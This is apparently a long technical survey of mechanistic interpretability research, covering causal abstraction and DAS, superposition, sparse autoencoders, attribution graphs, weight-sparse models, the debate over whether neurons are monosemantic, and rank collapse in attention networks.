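In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the toy network, they remove that part from the direction of $h_3$, which Makelov and colleagues consider correct. The patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ fails the test too.

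Applying the same calculation to the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for $h_3$. Rescaling what remains to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, gives exactly 5 for both directions. Neither version of the test can identify the right direction here, because the network's output is a single number and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. So Wu and colleagues are right that losing the effect doesn't by itself show that a direction is spurious. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because it also includes the result of patching the whole layer and the comparison with the residual stream.

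Wu and colleagues also object to Makelov and colleagues' use of the logit difference to measure success. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. A drop in the logit difference can be misleading when the model is nearly undecided. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. However, GPT-2 small is usually confident on this task. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together flip the answer. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments on facts, where the patches did change many answers.

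Wu and colleagues criticize those experiments for a different reason, which is that Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction matches a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't transfer to other facts. This is a good reason to require separate test data, but it doesn't affect the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they also found an IIA of only about 4% for the MLP and concluded that it carries hardly any information about name order. The two groups therefore agree about this layer but disagree about what a successful patch along a direction means.

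### Alignments that do the computation themselves

DAS only considers rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, one can match any network perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that changing the activations can produce every possible output.

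The three-number sum illustrates why. Suppose a layer contains the inputs in some scrambled form but has not added any of them. A sufficiently flexible alignment function can identify the inputs from the activations, compute $a + b$, and output the result as a coordinate. After the swap, the function's inverse returns activations for which the network gives the predicted answer. The IIA is then 100%, even though the alignment function computed the sum rather than the layer.

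Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. With nonlinear alignments, they reached an IIA above 80% for randomly initialised networks on the matching task from the DAS study. On the IOI task, they reached 100% with randomly initialised language models. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task.

Limiting the search to linear functions avoids the problem in its extreme form, but it assumes that models encode variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some variables are encoded nonlinearly, and a linear search could miss these. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. But one of their results suggests that complexity is informative, because perfect alignments needed less complex functions as training progressed. A simple alignment is therefore better evidence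 than a complex one with the same IIA.

### Several algorithms that pass the same test

Even a linear search can give more than one answer. Suppose three neurons store $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the output adds them in one step. Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the activations to (4, 5, 3). The output is 12, as predicted by the algorithm that computes $a + b$ first. Swapping along the direction halfway between the last two neurons gives (1, 5.5, 6.5) and an output of 13, as predicted by the algorithm that computes $b + c$ first. Both algorithms match the network on every pair of inputs, so each has an IIA of 100%, although the network computes neither partial sum as a separate step.

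Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguity in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two ways of explaining such a network. One can find a circuit and then interpret its parts, or one can propose an algorithm and then look for a place that implements it. Neither gave a unique explanation:

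- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations, in which the same neurons stood for different logic gates.
- Both of the algorithms they tested for XOR had an IIA of 100%.
- A single algorithm matched several different groups of neurons perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A detailed and a coarse description of the same mechanism, for example, do not count as incompatible.

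Ambiguity arises easily in the XOR network because the function has only four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source on which a wrong algorithm could fail. A language model task has far more pairs, but the model also has far more places to search, and nobody can enumerate all the alternative explanations. The results prove that passing these tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how many alternatives typically exist in a large model.

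Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it isn't enough to show that the model computes $a + b$ before adding $c$, since the rival algorithm predicts the same outputs.

### What makes a match informative

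DAS learns its rotation from labelled examples, so it needs the same kind of controls as a probe. Researchers should choose the type of alignment and the number of dimensions before the search. They should also run the same search on a network that can't contain the algorithm, such as one with random weights, and compare the scores. Training and test examples should differ in more than their order. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfitted when the training sentences used only a few names.

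The choice of alternative algorithms matters as much as the score. In the sum example, that means testing $b + c$ as well as $a + b$, on inputs where they predict different answers. It also means trying to split a proposed variable into simpler ones, the step that changed the interpretation of BERT's entailment variable. If two algorithms still match the network perfectly, the claim has to be limited to what they share or supported by other evidence, such as the weights. Researchers could measure how often these tests succeed by running them on networks whose internal algorithm is known. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to produce such networks by using interchange interventions during training to give a network the causal structure of a chosen algorithm.

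Researchers can also check which components write to a direction and which read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the direction they found in the residual stream with DAS. The S-inhibition heads write to it, as expected from the known IOI circuit. To find what the name movers read, they calculated which direction most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They generally recommend searching the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it, whereas the signal can bypass a patched MLP layer.

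Wu and colleagues traced the same variable through layer 8. The IIA was about 11% in the residual stream before the layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads, and 69% in the residual stream afterwards, so attention in this layer supplies much of the signal. No single head had an IIA above 0%, and the two in the known circuit together reached less than 20%. A head can contribute without changing any answers, so these results suggest that many heads help write a variable that occupies a single direction in the residual stream.

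## Features as the parts of circuits: sparse dictionaries, attribution graphs and the dispute over neurons

Distributed alignment search can find the direction that carries a variable, but only if researchers have named the variable in advance. To map a circuit for a behaviour that nobody has described yet, they need a general way of dividing activations into parts. Neurons are the obvious choice because the architecture supplies them and the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each one separately. This gives researchers more reason to treat a neuron as a real part of the computation than to treat an arbitrary direction as one. But many neurons, like the cat-and-car neuron from "Zoom In", respond to things that seem unrelated. Much of circuits research has therefore tried to replace neurons with units that each respond to one kind of thing. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped start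 that effort argued that most neurons already did.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Olah and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them partly overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small model in *Toy Models of Superposition* and showed that superposition occurs in it.

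The model receives a vector $x$ of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses $x$ into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then reconstructs it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Suppose there are two features but only one dimension. With $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the model stores the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one.

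| Features $x$ | Stored number $h$ | $W^\top h$ | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction fails only when both features are active. If each is independently active on 5% of inputs, both are active on 0.25%. For equally important features, the average loss is about 0.0008, compared with 0.0167 for a model that stores one feature perfectly and ignores the other. If both features are always active, superposition has no advantage.

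Models learn such solutions on their own during training. A model with five dimensions, trained on 20 features of varying importance that are always active, keeps only the five most important. Models trained on sparser features store more of them, in overlapping directions. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot filter out the interference.

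Elhage and colleagues also measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The formula gives 1/2 for the example with two features and 2/5 for the pentagon. The number of dimensions a representation occupies therefore does not indicate how many features it contains, even in a model where both numbers are known exactly.

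The toy model proves that superposition can occur, but its inventors thought it very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition either, because a neuron can respond to several features without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and one neuron computes the sum of the features while the other computes their difference. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features have perpendicular directions and the layer has enough dimensions for both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes this point about rotated features in general. It adds that polysemantic units also arise in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still classes superposition in large language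 models as a hypothesis.

A more realistic test uses a network that learned its features from ordinary text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) took an MLP layer with 8,192 sparsely active neurons from a trained language model and trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The dense layer's normalised error was 0.078, so a dense layer can approximate a sparse one eight times as wide. This makes it more plausible that ordinary dense layers are compressed versions of wider sparse ones, although this dense layer was explicitly trained to imitate a sparse one and ordinary layers are not.

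### What a sparse autoencoder learns

If features overlap, one can try to recover them by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small network trained on a model's activations. In its common form, it computes feature activations $f$ from an activation vector $x$, and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $f$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

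$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, usually fixed at length 1, and the set of directions is called a dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity. Suppose an activation extends 2 units along a feature's direction, no other feature overlaps with it, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The loss is then lowest when $f_i$ is 1.8, so the penalty makes $f_i$ slightly too small. If the activation extended only 0.15 units, $f_i$ would be 0. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest feature activations.

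*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The transformer's MLP layer had 512 neurons, and the dictionary studied most closely had 4,096 features. Many of these features, unlike the neurons, seemed to have a single meaning.

The SAE's training loss has no term for meaning or for the model's output. Training an SAE shows that a sparse dictionary can reconstruct the activations, so Joshi and colleagues class SAEs as evidence of association. They add that the dictionary may not be unique. Without further assumptions, no method can recover a system's underlying variables from unlabelled observations alone. A feature description that predicts when the feature activates on new text is also evidence of association, because it doesn't show what the rest of the model does with the feature.

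Researchers can test a feature's causal role by intervening on it. To set feature $i$ to a chosen value $c$, they add $(c - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation, where $f_i$ is the feature's current value and $d_i$ is its direction, and then run the later layers as usual. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature, while a high value steers the model towards it. If raising a feature that activates on French text makes the model write French, the direction can influence the language of the output. Ablating the feature on French text is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it, because a high value may push the activation far outside its usual range. A sensible control for both tests is a change of the same size in a random direction.

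"Understanding AI from the Inside" reports that some SAE features have passed causal tests of this kind. But SAEs have done poorly as general tools. They did no better than ordinary coordinates at locating variables on MIB, and they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models. "Methodological disaster zone", a commentary from Stanford, treats this as part of a broader complaint that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis.

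### Interpretable features in random transformers

A trained SAE may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine by hand, so researchers ask a language model to describe each feature from its activating examples. They then score each description by how well it identifies the tokens on which the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether this score depends on the transformer having learned anything.

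They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding left in place
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token, so that a word had no consistent embedding

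For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the descriptions. The control scored near chance, as it should. But the random transformers scored close to the trained one in many settings, and their SAEs reconstructed activations about as well. Randomised models scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, and the gap between them and trained models narrowed as the models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

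One reason is that text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network still maps the same word to similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find features for single words. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature active only on "cat" scores 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3 bits. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not increase in this way. The noise control also had a high spread, so a high value alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract.

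The study shows that the average score can be used as evidence of a learned computation only if the same procedure does worse on a randomised model. It does not show that features from trained models are spurious, because an SAE may correctly describe the simple computation that a random transformer performs.

### From a dictionary to an attribution graph

An SAE describes activations at one place in the model. Describing a circuit also requires knowing how earlier features produce later ones, and the nonlinear function in each MLP layer makes this hard to work out. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace connections between features directly through the weights.

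Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The predicted output of MLP layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}_{\text{dec}}\, f^k$$

where $f^k$ contains the features that read from layer $k$. This lets one feature stand for something that several layers would otherwise repeat. They then built what they called an attribution graph for a single prompt:

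1. **Replace the MLP layers.** Transcoder features take the place of neurons, which gives the replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected model now reproduces the original output exactly.
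3. **Calculate the edges.** With these quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, plus constants. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the fixed routes between them. A source with activation 2 and a total weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
4. **Prune.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
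5. **Intervene in the original model.** Group related features, strengthen or suppress a group, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The error terms would make even a useless dictionary match exactly, so the match in step 2 is not evidence for the features. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the evidence for it comes from the interventions in step 5. These can fail, because the original model may compute the same output differently from the transcoder.

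*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a test on 25 poems, they inserted features for a different final word at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word about 70% of the time.

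This is good evidence that features at the line break can determine how the line ends. Because the intervention changes only the activations at the line break, features that appear later can't explain the result. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often the model plans ahead without the intervention, since the inserted features may be stronger than natural ones.

Both papers list substantial limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error terms can carry much of the influence in a graph, but what they contain is unexplained. Inactive features don't appear, even when their absence matters. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attends where it does. On "Mrs Dursley … Mrs", it could show that information about "Dursley" reaches the second "Mrs", but it would leave out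 the matching of queries and keys that makes an induction head work.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of perturbing features in their replacement model with the effects in the original model. One layer after the perturbation, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got worse in later layers, so a long chain of features in a graph needs more checking than a single link.

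### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the problem by training models that are easier to reverse-engineer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero throughout training, including about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over many neurons.

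To find a circuit, they pruned the model to the smallest set of parts that could still do a simple task, replacing the activation of every other part with its mean. These circuits were about 16 times smaller, on average across tasks, than those from dense models that predicted text equally well. All the tasks involved Python code. One was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In its circuit, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either type, and another records which type it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the input, where it determines the answer.

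The model could still do the task when the team ablated everything except the few connections in this circuit, and it failed when they deleted those connections. This is causal evidence that the connections are both sufficient and necessary. The explanation is also simple enough to check against the weights. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They made some progress on linking sparse models to existing dense ones, but for now a circuit found in a sparse model is not evidence that a dense model does the task in the same way.

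### Were the neurons clean all along?

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who co-wrote "Zoom In", published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition, and that most neurons have one central meaning that earlier tools were too crude to reveal.

His leading example is the cat-and-car neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A V shape fits faces and cars more obviously than it fits the cat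 legs that Olah and colleagues also listed. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

For language models, the essay proposes a process that Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then starts responding to related ones. The newsletter thezvi quotes one example, a neuron that detected "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

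The essay also gives estimates for whole models:

| Model | What Cammarata counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | Neurons with a good automated explanation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity) | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

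With a random sample of 500, the sampling error on the 70% is only about 4 percentage points. The criterion is a much larger source of uncertainty. thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, since the model, the unit and the standard all changed. Counting poles also affects the result, because a neuron with one job at each end has two clean poles but does two jobs. The essay also suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as a single neuron with a few grouped meanings. If any set of meanings can be grouped, hardly any observation would count against the claim.

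IBTimes UK reports that Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and that a technical companion paper was still to come. The work has not been peer reviewed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time would give a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. According to HeadTopics, he also says researchers still have to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

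Almost all of the evidence reported from the essay is descriptive, because it concerns what makes a neuron fire. The V-shape account predicts how the neuron will respond to flames and snails, so it does more than name a pattern in the top images. But it doesn't test what the later layers do with the neuron's output. Cammarata now thinks of neurons as something like control flow. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he suggests asking "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out", a question that requires interventions to answer.

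The audits also need the controls that earlier work on descriptions lacked. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw a pattern in the top sentences for random directions in BERT about as often as for neurons. A language model that proposes a unifying theme for every neuron might also find themes for random directions. If the audit found one main function for most random directions, or for most neurons in an untrained model, we could learn little about training from the 90% figure.

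Other work gives some causal support for treating neurons as units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that support a common computation, without choosing the behaviours in advance. It found thousands of groups, for behaviours ranging from grammatical agreement and fixed phrases to copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons, less than 1% of the 14,336 in each layer, passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. This shows that such groups exist for some behaviours, but leaves open how the model handles the other prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends a similar position.

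*DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, also offers descriptive evidence on the other side. It shows three neurons from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. One responds to chemistry, biology and software, and another to mathematical notation and everyday prose. These are a few illustrations from a single layer of a very small model, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons. But the neuron for mathematics and prose had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, the highest of the three, so a neuron can score highly while responding to more than one kind of content.

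Even if every neuron had a single meaning, superposition would not disappear. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each one writes along its own direction in a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of those directions can be perpendicular, so the rest must overlap. Single-meaning neurons would make it easier to list the parts of a circuit, but measurements of the residual stream would still mix signals from many neurons.

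### Judging methods by their usefulness

Disappointing results with SAEs led some researchers to question whether finding the right parts should be the goal at all. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued for choosing a concrete problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest method first, with complete reverse-engineering no longer the main aim. They took this position partly because of their own experience with SAEs. When the group tested SAEs for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, ordinary linear probes did better, especially on prompts unlike those used in training.

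The argument is strong for anyone who needs a tool. A measurable task can show that a method has failed, which an appealing list of features can't, and it allows a fair comparison with simpler alternatives such as probes and prompting. Such a task would have exposed the weakness of the automated scores sooner, because a transformer with random weights can't do anything useful.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task doesn't show where else the method will work. They point to probes that predict a property accurately even though steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour, and to circuits that fail on slightly different prompts. In their example, changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests in a test. This supports a claim about the prompts and changes tested, but it doesn't establish that the activation is the model's only mechanism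 for refusal, or that the change will stop new ways of getting round the model's safeguards.

They present causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach that lets researchers state in advance when a success should carry over. One of their examples is a type of autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, training cannot separate them, and a tool for adjusting sentiment may also shift the topic. A practical test would not reveal this if its examples had the same correlation.

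Such guarantees hold only if their assumptions do, and nobody can fully check those assumptions for a large language model. A pragmatist can also respond by testing on more varied prompts, which Joshi and colleagues would welcome. The disagreement matters most when the claim is about how a model works. A linear probe that reliably detects harmful requests succeeds by pragmatic standards even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads.

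## What rank measures in a transformer

The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent dimensions. Measuring it is simpler than naming the parts of a representation, as neuron audits and sparse dictionaries try to do. (Some work on language models also uses "rank" for a different quantity, a token's place in a list sorted by probability.) The measured rank depends on the matrix and formula that researchers choose. The architecture or the data can also make it low even when the model doesn't compute with those few dimensions.

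### Three ways to count dimensions

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, which measures the size of the matrix along that direction. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero. Trained matrices rarely contain exact zeros, so a direction that contributes almost nothing counts as much as the largest one. Two other measures take size into account. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total, they are

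$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal $k$ when $k$ directions have equal shares and the rest have none. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the exact rank is 4, the effective rank is about 1.18 and the participation ratio is about 1.06. The participation ratio is lower because it squares the shares, which gives small ones less weight than they have in the effective rank.

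Researchers can compute the shares from the singular values or from their squares, and the choice matters. If the four shares above come from the squares, the singular values themselves have shares of about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, which gives an effective rank of 2.2 for the same matrix. (The examples below use squares.)

None of these measures accounts for what later layers read. If the next layer ignored the direction with the 97% share and read the other three, the model would be using three dimensions at that point, despite an effective rank close to 1.

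### Where low rank can come from

Rank findings concern five kinds of matrix, and each can have a low rank for reasons unrelated to use.

| Object | Rows and columns | Possible source of low rank |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A layer's or head's inputs and outputs | The size of the head |
| Attention pattern | Attending and attended positions | Most positions attend to the first token |
| Token representations at one layer | Positions in one prompt, and coordinates | A short prompt, or a large vector that all positions share |
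| Activations across a dataset | Prompts and coordinates | Similar prompts, or a few coordinates with very large values |
| Output logits | Prompts and vocabulary tokens | The width of the residual stream |

A head's size limits the exact rank of its weights, so it is useful to compare them with random matrices of the same shape. The weights alone also don't show how large the inputs are along each direction. Suppose a matrix multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1, for an effective rank of about 1.06. If the inputs have size 0.01 along the first direction and 5 along the second, the outputs have sizes 0.1 and 5, so nearly all of the output comes from the direction that contributes little to the effective rank.

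In a decoder-only transformer, the exact rank of an attention pattern is uninformative. Every position gives some weight to itself and none to later positions, so the pattern is a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and such a matrix always has full rank. The effective rank varies. If each token in a 100-token text gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to itself, the exact rank is 100 but the effective rank is about 1.13.

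Heavy attention to the first token is common. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, found it in the last layer of an ordinary model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the first token is a marker for the start of the text. They also cite evidence that dropping such tokens from a model's stored context hurts its performance, so this attention isn't simply wasted. A low effective rank doesn't show what the head contributes. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, and that token's value vector is close to zero, almost everything the head writes comes from the other 10%.

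A large shared vector has a similar effect on token representations. Suppose each of 20 tokens is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and its own vector of length 1, and all 21 vectors are perpendicular to one another. Any two tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the effective rank is 1.08. Subtracting the average token from each one raises the effective rank to 19.

The choice of prompts can limit the rank measured across a dataset. If researchers run "The … is in" with 50 different landmarks, the last position can have at most 50 different vectors, so the rank can't exceed 50 however wide the model is. A single coordinate can also dominate the result. If one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the effective rank is about 2.1 and the participation ratio about 1.2. Researchers can check for these problems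 by using more varied prompts, subtracting the mean and rescaling the coordinates. A rank that stays low after these checks is stronger evidence, though still descriptive.

### Rank collapse in pure attention

The most developed theory of rank in transformers concerns token representations. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studies networks that have attention layers but no MLPs and no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). It proves that, under certain conditions, the token representations in these networks converge to a single vector as depth increases, so the matrix of representations approaches rank one. The paper calls this rank collapse.

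The proof decomposes the representations as $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, where $x$ is a vector that all tokens share and $R$ contains each token's difference from $x$.

1. Substitute this into the attention scores. A softmax doesn't change when the same number is added to every score in a row, so some terms drop out. Apart from the scaling, this leaves
$$R\,W_{QK}R^\top + \mathbf{1}r^\top$$
where $r$ gives each attended position a score that is the same for every attending token.
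2. If only the second term existed, all tokens would attend in the same way and would be identical after one layer. Differences in attention therefore come from the first term, which contains $R$ twice.
3. Averaging the shared vector $x$ just returns $x$. New differences between tokens arise only when the differences in attention multiply $R$ again, so they depend on the cube of $R$.

The shared part of the keys drops out in the first step. In this setting it does not affect where tokens attend, however much it lowers the effective rank.

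In each layer, the size of $R$ is at most $c$ times its previous size cubed, where $c$ depends on the size of the weights. After $L$ layers, this gives

$$\|R_L\| \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|R_0\|^{3^L}$$

With $c = 1$ and an initial size of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The convergence is called doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth. With an initial size of 2, however, the bound rises to 8 and then 512, so it does not guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues observed collapse in experiments well outside the range their bound covers.

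The proof for several heads uses a form of path expansion, and every path through the layers collapses in the same way. MLPs can slow the collapse by magnifying the differences between tokens. Skip connections add paths that bypass layers, including one that carries the original input directly to the output. If every layer's value weights are zero, the input passes through unchanged at any depth. This example proves that skip connections can prevent collapse, but not that they always do.

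Dong and colleagues tested the theory on BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, using excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. Without skip connections, the token representations in all three models quickly became almost identical, both before and after training. Keeping the MLPs didn't seem to help, but the group cautioned that removing skip connections from a trained model gives its MLPs inputs unlike those they were trained on. This intervention shows that skip connections prevent the collapse, but not that the intact models compute with low-rank representations, since the collapse doesn't occur in them.

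To find out which paths trained models use, Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters and identify the corners of a point set's outer boundary. They then measured accuracy using only a random sample of paths of a given length. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that transformers rely almost entirely on short paths.

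That conclusion is too strong, because the test measures only whether paths of one length are sufficient on their own. An induction head needs an earlier head's output to attend to the right place, but it may still contribute little without the model's other paths. Sampling also favours short paths. With six layers and two heads per layer, there are 12 paths of length one and 240 of length four, so a sample of a given size leaves out far more of the longer ones.

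### How collapse slows training

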